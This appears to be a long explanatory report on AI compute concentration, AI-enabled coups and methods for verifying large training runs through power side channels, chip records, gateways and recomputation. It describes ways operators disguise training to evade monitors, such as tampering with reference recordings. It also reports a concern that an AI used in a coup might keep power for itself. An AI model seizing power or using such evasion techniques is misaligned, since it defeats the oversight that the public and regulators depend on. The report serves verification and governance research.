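Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to turn a lead into control. A developer could design autonomous weapons without involving human workers who might raise the alarm, or hack robots and weapons that the army already uses. It would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. An elected leader could instead use AI to produce propaganda and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

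Events in 2026 suggest that companies are far from able to do this against a functioning state. Anthropic disabled its best models the day it received the order, although it disputed the reasons. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company insisted that the military not use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The same events make a coup by officials look more plausible than one by a company. A few people in government decided who could use two of the most capable models, and they did not have to explain why. Competition between developers offers limited protection against a coup by officials, because if four of five possible suppliers refused to make a military system obey one leader, the fifth could still agree.

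### Four replies

Exclusive access would be harder to obtain if rival companies had similar amounts of compute, and the forecasts give OpenAI and Google fairly similar amounts in 2027. Davidson and colleagues agree that a single leading project would be much more dangerous than several, but they still see a serious risk with several because executives or senior officials could exploit their positions. Rivals can check one another only if they can see what the others are doing. A government could also end the rivalry by merging the companies into a national project, so Davidson and colleagues advise against centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

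Open models, which anyone can download and run, could also shorten a lead. If they matched the best private models within six months, nobody would have exclusive access to a capability for longer than that. But users still need chips to run them, so open models do more to reduce gaps in capability than gaps in the number of copies each user can run. A company with 10 million H100e could run a thousand times as many copies of the same model as a university with 10,000.

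States also control the land and electricity that data centres need. Police can enter a data centre, and a utility can cut off its power. On-site generators would not help for long if the government closed the gas pipeline. This control is a strong safeguard against a company openly seizing power, provided that officials notice in time and don't depend on the company's systems to respond. It does not protect against a head of state who already commands the police.

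Distributing powerful AI widely would prevent a small group from monopolising it, but more people could then use it to design weapons or attack computer networks. Davidson and colleagues propose a middle course, in which developers share capabilities with several independent institutions, audit models for hidden loyalties, and publish how they use their compute. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier. These measures would not stop every leader, but a company's chief executive could not remove some of them, such as government oversight, alone.

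A commenter on the Alignment Forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* warns that an AI used in a coup might keep power for itself if it had goals of its own. People attempting a coup would have to trust AI with great power while most humans opposed them, so they could not easily use humans to supervise it.

### Influence without a coup

Companies can affect political life without overthrowing a government. Marciniak, writing in September 2026 about human rights in the EU, uses the term "private governance" to describe how a company's contracts and technical decisions can work like public rules when the people affected cannot negotiate them. He considers the risk to rights greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and not open to review. Data centres' demand for electricity can also affect the public, as in London,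 where it has competed with new housing for limited grid capacity.

Marciniak does not treat concentration as a violation of rights in itself. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so a customer cannot use it directly against every decision by a cloud company. Protection has to come from laws on data, competition, employment and AI. His article is a narrative review, so he chose sources to illustrate how harm could occur and did not measure how often it does.

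In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave "power centralisation" an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. Their average estimate was an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 11%.

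The 18% covers more than the chance of a coup, because the survey's definition of power centralisation included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A financial loss of more than $100 billion, about an eighth of what five hyperscalers were expected to spend on capital projects in 2026, was enough to count as catastrophic. The experts were also stating personal beliefs, and each rated severity only for risks in their own field.

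The experts who gave estimates put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for power centralisation, with widely overlapping intervals. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%) were the most common choices. The panel's answers therefore give little support to concentrating or dispersing compute in a way that reduces one of these risks by greatly increasing the other.

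The panel rated companies that supply compute, cloud services and data as the least vulnerable to AI risks, and gave them relatively little responsibility for preventing harm. It gave most of the responsibility to governments and model developers. That division is reasonable for risks that arise from a model's design, but less so for power centralisation, because the cloud companies decide which developers get the chips.

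## How large training runs could be monitored

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to publish how they use their compute. Such reports, like the reports of training runs that developers make under compute thresholds, do little good unless outsiders can check them. An inspector needs to know where the large data centres are, who uses them, whether the chips are training models or doing other work, and whether each declared run took place as described. Concentration makes the sites fairly easy to find but individual runs harder to pick out, because a run large enough to trigger legal duties is only a small part of a leading developer's work.

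Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest survey of monitoring methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research institute RAND. They treat declared and undeclared uses of compute as separate problems, because a developer could report one run truthfully and hide another. They think states could eventually combine six largely independent methods: security features in chips, taps on network cables, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers have developed them much further.

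### Finding the sites and tracing the chips

Satellite images and permits reveal many of the largest campuses. But the 99 sites in Epoch AI's dataset hold only an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, and a government could hide a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of building. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a site would cost more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal it.

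Inspectors could also trace chips from the factory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an international directory of data-centre AI chips and their owners. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips at the time, so inspectors could count the output there and record each later sale.

Chips sold before the directory began would be harder to trace. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled to China start at 300,000 H100e. If someone gathered that many at one site and ran them at 40% of their rated speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days.

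### Rented and owned capacity

Once inspectors know about a site, they have to find out who uses its chips. Cloud companies already have much of this information in their billing and maintenance data. Heim and colleagues propose that these companies also verify large customers' identities and plans, but the United States has no general rule that requires this.

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with other companies. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026. Even Nvidia, which sells chips to those suppliers, told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI.

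Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips their AI laboratories use, so no outside company has comparable records. A utility knows how much electricity a campus uses, and a chip maker knows how many chips it delivered, but neither knows how the owner divides the chips between a new model and its other products. This is why Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind's compute is so wide.

| | Developer rents | Developer's parent company owns |
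|---|---|---|
| Who knows how many chips the developer uses | The developer and its cloud companies | The parent company |
| Outside records | Contracts, invoices, power and traffic data | Chip deliveries and the site's electricity use |
| Who could report an undeclared run | The cloud company or employees | Employees |
| Main weakness | The cloud company may depend on the customer or see only part of a run | The same executives control the run and the records |

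A regulator could require the division that runs Google's or Meta's data centres to keep the same records as a cloud company, and inspectors could check them on site. When a company rents its data centre to another developer, it becomes an outside party that could report on that developer's use. After Anthropic rented Colossus 1, for example, SpaceX could report how many of its chips Anthropic was using and for how long.

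A cloud company's records show how much compute a customer used, but not necessarily which model the customer trained or on what data.

### How small a notifiable run is

The size of a run compared with the whole fleet determines how precise the monitoring must be. H100e figures assume 8-bit numbers, but developers often train with 16-bit numbers, which halve the H100's speed to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the rest of OpenAI's fleet slows down in the same proportion, and training achieves 40% of the rated speed, the 1.74 million H100e it had at the end of 2025 deliver

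1.74 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take about 40 hours, with a range of 32 to 56 hours based on Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of the fleet. Training with 8-bit numbers could shorten the run. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about four hours.

| Developer | Fleet, December 2025 (million H100e) | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Outside companies with records of most use |
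|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 40 hours | 4 hours | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 44 hours | 4 hours | No |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 58 hours | 6 hours | Yes |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 69 hours | 7 hours | No |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 112 hours | 11 hours | No |

No developer would stop all its other work for a single run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 90 days needs about 32,000 H100e, less than 2% of OpenAI's fleet. One building at the Abilene campus, with about 127,000 H100e, could complete the same run in 23 days.

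This makes it hard to find a hidden run by accounting for a company's total compute. Suppose inspectors add up all the work OpenAI declares in a year and compare it with what its chips could have done. If the comparison is accurate to within 5%, up to 438 hours of the whole fleet's time could go unexplained, enough for eleven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A 1% error would still leave room for two. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring from outside the chips suits rules under which a small undeclared fraction of compute would not matter much.

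The problem gets worse as fleets grow. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, the 40-hour run would take ten hours. Measuring a company's total capacity therefore can't show whether it has stayed below a fixed threshold, so inspectors need to distinguish one job from another.

### Recognising training from electrical current

In each training step, chips run the model on a batch of data, work backwards to calculate how the parameters should change, and then update the parameters. Inference involves only the first stage. During the update, the chips mostly move data in and out of memory, so their power draw briefly drops.

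In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used patterns in electrical current to identify the work running on one Nvidia H200. They clamped a current probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data.

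They then tried to disguise training in four ways, each time testing a classifier that had learned only from the other three disguises. It recognised at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary inference with short updates to a small set of added parameters, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Also checking for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%.

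An external probe is harder to falsify than the chip's own readings, because the operator controls the software that reports those readings and could replay old ones from permitted work while the chip did something else. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari that reached about 98% accuracy using Nvidia chips' own readings, although detection fell to 43% against the hardest disguise.

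*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to detect forbidden work without needing examples of it. Kimpson fitted a model to recordings of an H200 GPU's supply current during inference and idle time, and the model flagged any current that looked different. On the test day it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

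In a data centre with a probe on each of 100,000 chips, that false-alarm rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so inspectors could look for simultaneous alarms, but both studies tested only one chip. Their models were also small, with at most 21 billion parameters in Gargiulo and Kulp's test and 168 million in Kimpson's.

Kimpson's method also depends on complete and untampered reference recordings. Leaving out idle time causes an obvious fault, because the alarm then stays on almost constantly when the chip is idle. Tampering is more dangerous. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training. A test with undisguised training would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of it.

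### Monitoring a whole site

A single meter for a whole site would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two meter readings a second.

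Extreme variation in the amount of work per step was the only one of eight methods that succeeded in hiding the rhythm. It concealed up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small training experiments, the variation also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%.

These results come from simulated power data in which the main job takes 90% of the power used for AI work. A run on 32,000 H100e would use only about 3% of the finished Abilene campus, so its rhythm would be much fainter in the site's total power use. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Separate meters for each building or row of servers would help but cost more.

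Hiding a run also takes only a small share of a large company's annual compute. Even if it required 267% more compute, a 40-hour run would occupy OpenAI's fleet for about 147 hours, or less than 2% of a year.

Inspectors could monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre instead of its electricity use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a gateway on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside. The gateway would calculate a hash of all the data passing through it, a short code that would no longer match the data if anyone changed it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick some at random, and the operator would have to supply the original data to a secure facility and show that the declared work produced that data.

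If a fraction *q* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data passes through the gateway. The gateway would make it harder to take a secretly trained model, or its answers, out of the data centre unnoticed, but it would not detect the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

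Taps on the cables between chips could reveal more about the computation, but according to Baker and colleagues, tapping all of that traffic would require chip companies to redesign the connecting hardware.

### Records kept by the chips

Chips could also record which programs they run. Confidential computing lets a chip run an approved program without exposing its data, then sign a statement of which program it ran. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others have built or announced versions of it. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute used such technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

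These records are only as reliable as the chip's security, and the operator has unlimited physical access to the chip. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this security technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Shavit's proposal combines chip records with physical inspection. Each chip would save a hash of the model parameters in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, or have the operator send them to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the saved hashes. The developer would then have to show which declared run each hash came from.

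The number of inspections depends on the chance, *q*, that one randomly chosen chip contains evidence of the run. To catch a run with probability *p*, inspectors must check at least

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

chips. Suppose OpenAI's fleet consisted of 1.74 million H100s. At full speed, performing 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days would take about 39,000 of them, or 2.2%. A chip that saves a hash every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in that time, so *q* is about 2.1%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors would have to check 109 chips a month, or about 1,300 a year.

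A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 13,000 checks a year, because a run at that limit would use a tenth as many chips. Spreading a run over a longer period hardly helps the developer avoid detection, since inspectors return each month. The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a hash saved before a run crossed the limit would not prove a violation.

Shavit expects one inspector to be able to check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, it would take about 120 inspectors to monitor the world's 16 million running H100-equivalents for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Finding a run of the same size in a fleet ten times larger takes about ten times as many checks, so a fixed threshold becomes more expensive to enforce as fleets grow.

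The number of inspectors looks manageable, but the chips would need software that logs their memory and that the operator can't disable. Chip makers would have to authorise only versions of the software that include this logging, and the logging would also need to identify where in memory a model's parameters are stored.

### Recomputing part of a declared run

Chip records can link a chip to a declared run, but inspectors still need to know whether the declaration is true. Shavit proposed that they check it by repeating small parts of the training. His proposal adapts proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove they had trained a model.

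During training, the developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the settings and the data used in each step. Inspectors choose a segment at random, load the parameters from its start, *Wᵢ*, and repeat the next *k* steps. They then compare their result, *W′ᵢ₊ₖ*, with the parameters the developer saved:

‖*W′ᵢ₊ₖ* − *Wᵢ₊ₖ*‖ < *ε*

The left side is the distance between the two sets of parameters. The tolerance *ε* is needed because chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same work.

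The check is useful only if the developer can't prepare the chosen segments after learning which ones they are. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a solution in which the developer first publishes a hash of its records. The segments are then chosen using a random number that did not exist when the hash was published, such as one from the next block of a blockchain. The developer can delete the segments that were not chosen, which saves storage.

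Longer segments reduce storage further because the developer saves the model less often, but each check takes more work and locates errors less precisely. *OVIG* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the detail of the check and the resources the evidence requires.

Checking a training run by recomputation can take fairly little computation. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 100,000 segments, of which 1% are false. Checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. They contain 0.3% of the run's computation, which 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could repeat in about nine days, provided the model fits on them.

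A more serious difficulty is that a developer might forge records that pass verification. Researchers have already forged records that pass the original version of proof-of-learning. Shavit faces a harder case, because a developer hiding a violation knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on training. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated this kind of proof as needing research and development.

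Forgery would be harder if the developer had to commit to its data and settings before training. Inspectors could also require every run to start from parameters produced by a known random-number generator, which would stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones. Committing to data in advance is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

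Recomputation also cannot show that the developer has declared every run. OpenAI could pass every test on a declared model while 2% of its chips trained a model it had not declared. Inspectors would need power measurements, chip records or information from staff to find the undeclared run.

### Confidentiality, cost and readiness

To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the developer's data, code and model parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets. To protect them, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips with no outside connection. The developer loads its records there, and inspectors receive only the result of an agreed test, such as pass or fail. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors supply and secure the machines while the developer controls what leaves the building.

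Sensors and network taps could also be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides examine, and taking apart random devices to check for hidden parts. They are more cautious about chips that refuse to run unapproved work, since whoever approves the work could disable another country's data centres. Some proposals would require several parties to approve each run, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype.

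Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, of which 1% is $500 million and 20% is $10 billion. Putting a sensor on every data-centre chip would require millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

| Method | What it can show | State of development | What it still needs |
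|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Where large sites are | In use | No new hardware |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Records exist | A duty to report |
| Current probe on each chip | Training, inference or other work | Tested on single chips | Secure probes and tests on large clusters |
| Site power meter | Large synchronised training | Tested in simulation | Secure meters and tests at real sites |
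| Gateway on external cables | Whether incoming and outgoing data match declared work | Designed | The gateway and a secure facility |
| Signed chip records | Which programs and data a chip used | Limited versions available | More secure chips |
| Chip inspections with memory records | Which run a chip took part in | Proposed | Tamper-resistant logging |
| Recomputation | Whether a declared run is genuine | Published methods | A trusted cluster and better protection against forgery |

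Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new equipment and can reveal violations on chips a company owns as well as those it rents. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, which suggests that many people might notice a large undeclared run. But a company could limit knowledge of the run to a small, loyal group, and Baker and colleagues expect the number of people involved to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

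### Embedded evaluators

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could provide some of the missing outside scrutiny. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training and speak to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These evaluators could, in principle, compare the company's declared runs with the schedule that assigns jobs to its chips. This would need no new hardware, but executives could still keep a secret run off the schedule.

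The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic has also given employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The six researchers would have to read internal risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests.

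On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised, because each evaluator gets only what its project requires.

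Six people will work on Apollo's project for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to work against their developers, whether the models have tried to do so, and whether monitoring would reveal it. They will not examine whether OpenAI has declared all its large training runs.

Evaluators' freedom to publish is also limited. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. Under the November agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect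 its conclusions.

Checking how much compute a run used may be easier for these evaluators than judging whether the resulting model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to infer from a test how a model will behave in other settings. A record of the chips used and the hours they ran doesn't require that inference. Such a record would be most useful at Google and Meta, where no separate cloud company keeps a second set, but under the White House accord the two companies promised only to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

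## How distributed and cheaper training limit monitoring

Inspectors have a chance of finding a large training run because it needs thousands of chips, usually on one campus. The link between big sites and capable models is weakening because developers can now spread a run over distant sites, need less compute each year for the same result, and do more of the work outside the main training run.

### Why chips must exchange updates

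Developers often divide each batch of training data among groups of chips, with each group holding its own copy of the model. The groups average the changes they calculate, known as gradients, and all apply the same update so that the copies don't drift apart. In a data centre, this exchange happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

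Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days. Training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would have taken about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each of *M* sites starts from the same parameters, *θ*, and trains alone for *H* steps, ending with its own version, *θₘ*. The sites then calculate their average change:

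Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θₘ*)

The sites use Δ to update the shared parameters, then start again from the result. If *H* is 500, they send one five-hundredth as much data, with only a small loss of quality in the original experiments. The loss grows with the number of sites. In later tests, eight sites needed about 1.5 times as much compute as one to reach the same quality, and Epoch AI's rough extrapolation is that 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

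Developers can also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so 896 bits replaced the usual 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept the unsent changes and added them to later messages. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent every change at every step.

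### One company linking its own campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. Google has already split the training of a frontier model, Gemini 2.5, across nearby buildings. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

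Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates whether distributed training could work at a much larger scale. Its example is a network of 23 US sites with a combined 10 GW, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. In 100 days they would complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as large as that of xAI's Grok 4, the largest known at the time. The sites would have just under five seconds to process each batch, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for them to exchange the results. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cover the distance, and transmitting the data at 6 million gigabits per second takes about another 190 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

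Permits for thousands of kilometres of cable between data centres would be harder to get than the money, and every link can fail. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to link sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. Microsoft already plans a network for training across regions.

Google DeepMind's newer system, Decoupled DiLoCo, does not need dedicated fibre. Each site trains at its own pace and sends pieces of its model to a central program, which merges what has arrived without waiting for slow or broken sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

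The system also loses less time to chip failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means a failure every 26 seconds. With eight independent groups, 88% of the chips' time was productive, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can continue without its broken chips and 27% for one that cannot. The resulting models were about equally good, but the largest one tested for quality had only 9 billion parameters, so a frontier run could still bring difficulties that did not appear in these tests.

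A company that links its own campuses is still one organisation with records of every site, but inspectors would have to add those records up, as they would for a run split across clouds. They would also find it harder to repeat part of a declared run, because the result depends on the order in which the sites' updates arrived. Google's system logs that order so that engineers can replay a run exactly, and inspectors could ask for the same log.

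### Training over the internet

Training runs that pool many people's chips are far smaller. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training data, so the table's figures for these runs are the published parameter count times the published token count times six. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Run | Where it took place | Parameters; tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Fraction of Grok 4 |
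|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI's own data centre | Not published | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Nearby Google buildings | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Google's 2026 test | Four US regions | 12 billion; not published | Not published | Unknown, but small |
| Covenant-72B | About 17 participants at a time | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/19,000 |
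| Orion-100B | 48 chips in five US data centres | 100 billion; 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1/760,000 |

Google's test was small, since even training on 10 trillion tokens would have taken only 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Orion-100B has the most parameters of the training runs over the internet, but it stopped after two days. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls the run a demonstration of the system, not a complete training run.

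Covenant-72B is the largest completed internet run. Anyone could join without approval, and at least 70 participants did so during the run in return for rewards. But each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, so few people could take part from home. Pluralis-8B comes closer to volunteers sharing spare computers. Each machine held only part of the model, so owners of consumer graphics cards could contribute. *Agora* (2026) reports that the 40-day run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place.

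Covenant's network was probably further behind the largest data centres than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI put the network's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 of a leading site's. But an average round processed roughly 200 million tokens in 21 minutes, which implies 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or about 1/4,000 of the leading site's speed. Epoch AI's figure is close to the rated peak of all the connected chips, including those whose work the network did not use.

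The computing power used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates the gap would shrink fourfold a year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years but doubts that the trend will last that long, because organisers would have to attract an enormous number of chips.

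Internet training runs are much closer to the legal thresholds than to the frontier. If their compute kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level in March 2026, a run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in the spring of 2027 and 10²⁶ around the end of that year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is conceivable. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. But many of its computers would be much less effective at training a language model, and neither Pluralis-8B nor Orion-100B came close to Covenant-72B's total compute.

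When a model is trained over the internet, no single cloud company has records of the whole run. The run still has organisers, though. Covenant's organisers published their methods and scored participants' contributions, so a regulator would know whom to ask. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit how small a training run regulators can control by monitoring large data centres. In 2026 that limit was about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

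### The same capability for less compute

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same result with less compute each year. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Other estimates are much higher. Aaron Scher tentatively estimated in 2025 that the fall was about 60-fold a year, based on how little compute newer models needed to match older ones on standard tests.

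These estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Test scores also reflect later training and better data, including answers written by stronger models. Costs fall faster for developers catching up than for those at the frontier, who have no stronger model to learn from.

If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, it takes ln(10) ÷ ln(*g*) years to fall tenfold. The table applies this to a capability that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP.

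| Yearly reduction | Time until it needs only 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

A model with that capability would therefore stay above the EU's threshold for about 25 months at the slow rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate. The 60-fold rate is unlikely to last two years, because by then a model with that capability would need only as much compute as Pluralis-8B used.

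As training requires less compute, a small network would eventually be able to reach the same capability. A network of Covenant's size performs about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days. Without adding chips, it could reach that capability after nearly five years if the compute required falls threefold each year, or nearly three years if it falls sixfold. It might take longer in practice, because some efficient methods need fast connections between chips.

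A regulator could lower the threshold as costs fall, but this would bring in smaller developers and require more inspections. If the threshold stays where it is, models just below it will become more capable every year.

### Compute outside the main run

After a model's first stage of training, a developer can also improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which can take more chip time than updating the model. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run that the company Prime Intellect organised over the internet, generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model.

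This makes the total depend on what the developer counts. Suppose a model takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its first stage, 10²⁵ for reinforcement-learning updates and 4 × 10²⁵ to generate the attempts. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without the attempts and 1.3 × 10²⁶ with them, so it passes a threshold of 10²⁶ only if they are counted. California's law explicitly includes reinforcement learning, and the EU's AI Act mentions synthetic data, training material that models write. Even with clear definitions, inspectors would have to distinguish inference used for training from inference used to serve customers.

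Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are also easier to spread across sites, because the machines generating attempts can use a model that is a few updates old instead of waiting for each update. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10 GW cluster to go to this kind of work, which would leave less for the closely synchronised runs that are easiest to detect with site power meters.

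Some gains in capability need no further training. A model often does better on a hard problem if it can write out a longer chain of reasoning or make several attempts. Two companies with the same model can therefore have quite different capabilities if one can run far more inference, and training thresholds do not count that compute.

### How much time monitoring buys

Even so, the largest holders of compute usually reach new capabilities first. They can apply every efficiency gain to a bigger run and afford the experiments needed to find the next gain. Monitoring these holders would give governments some warning before others catch up.

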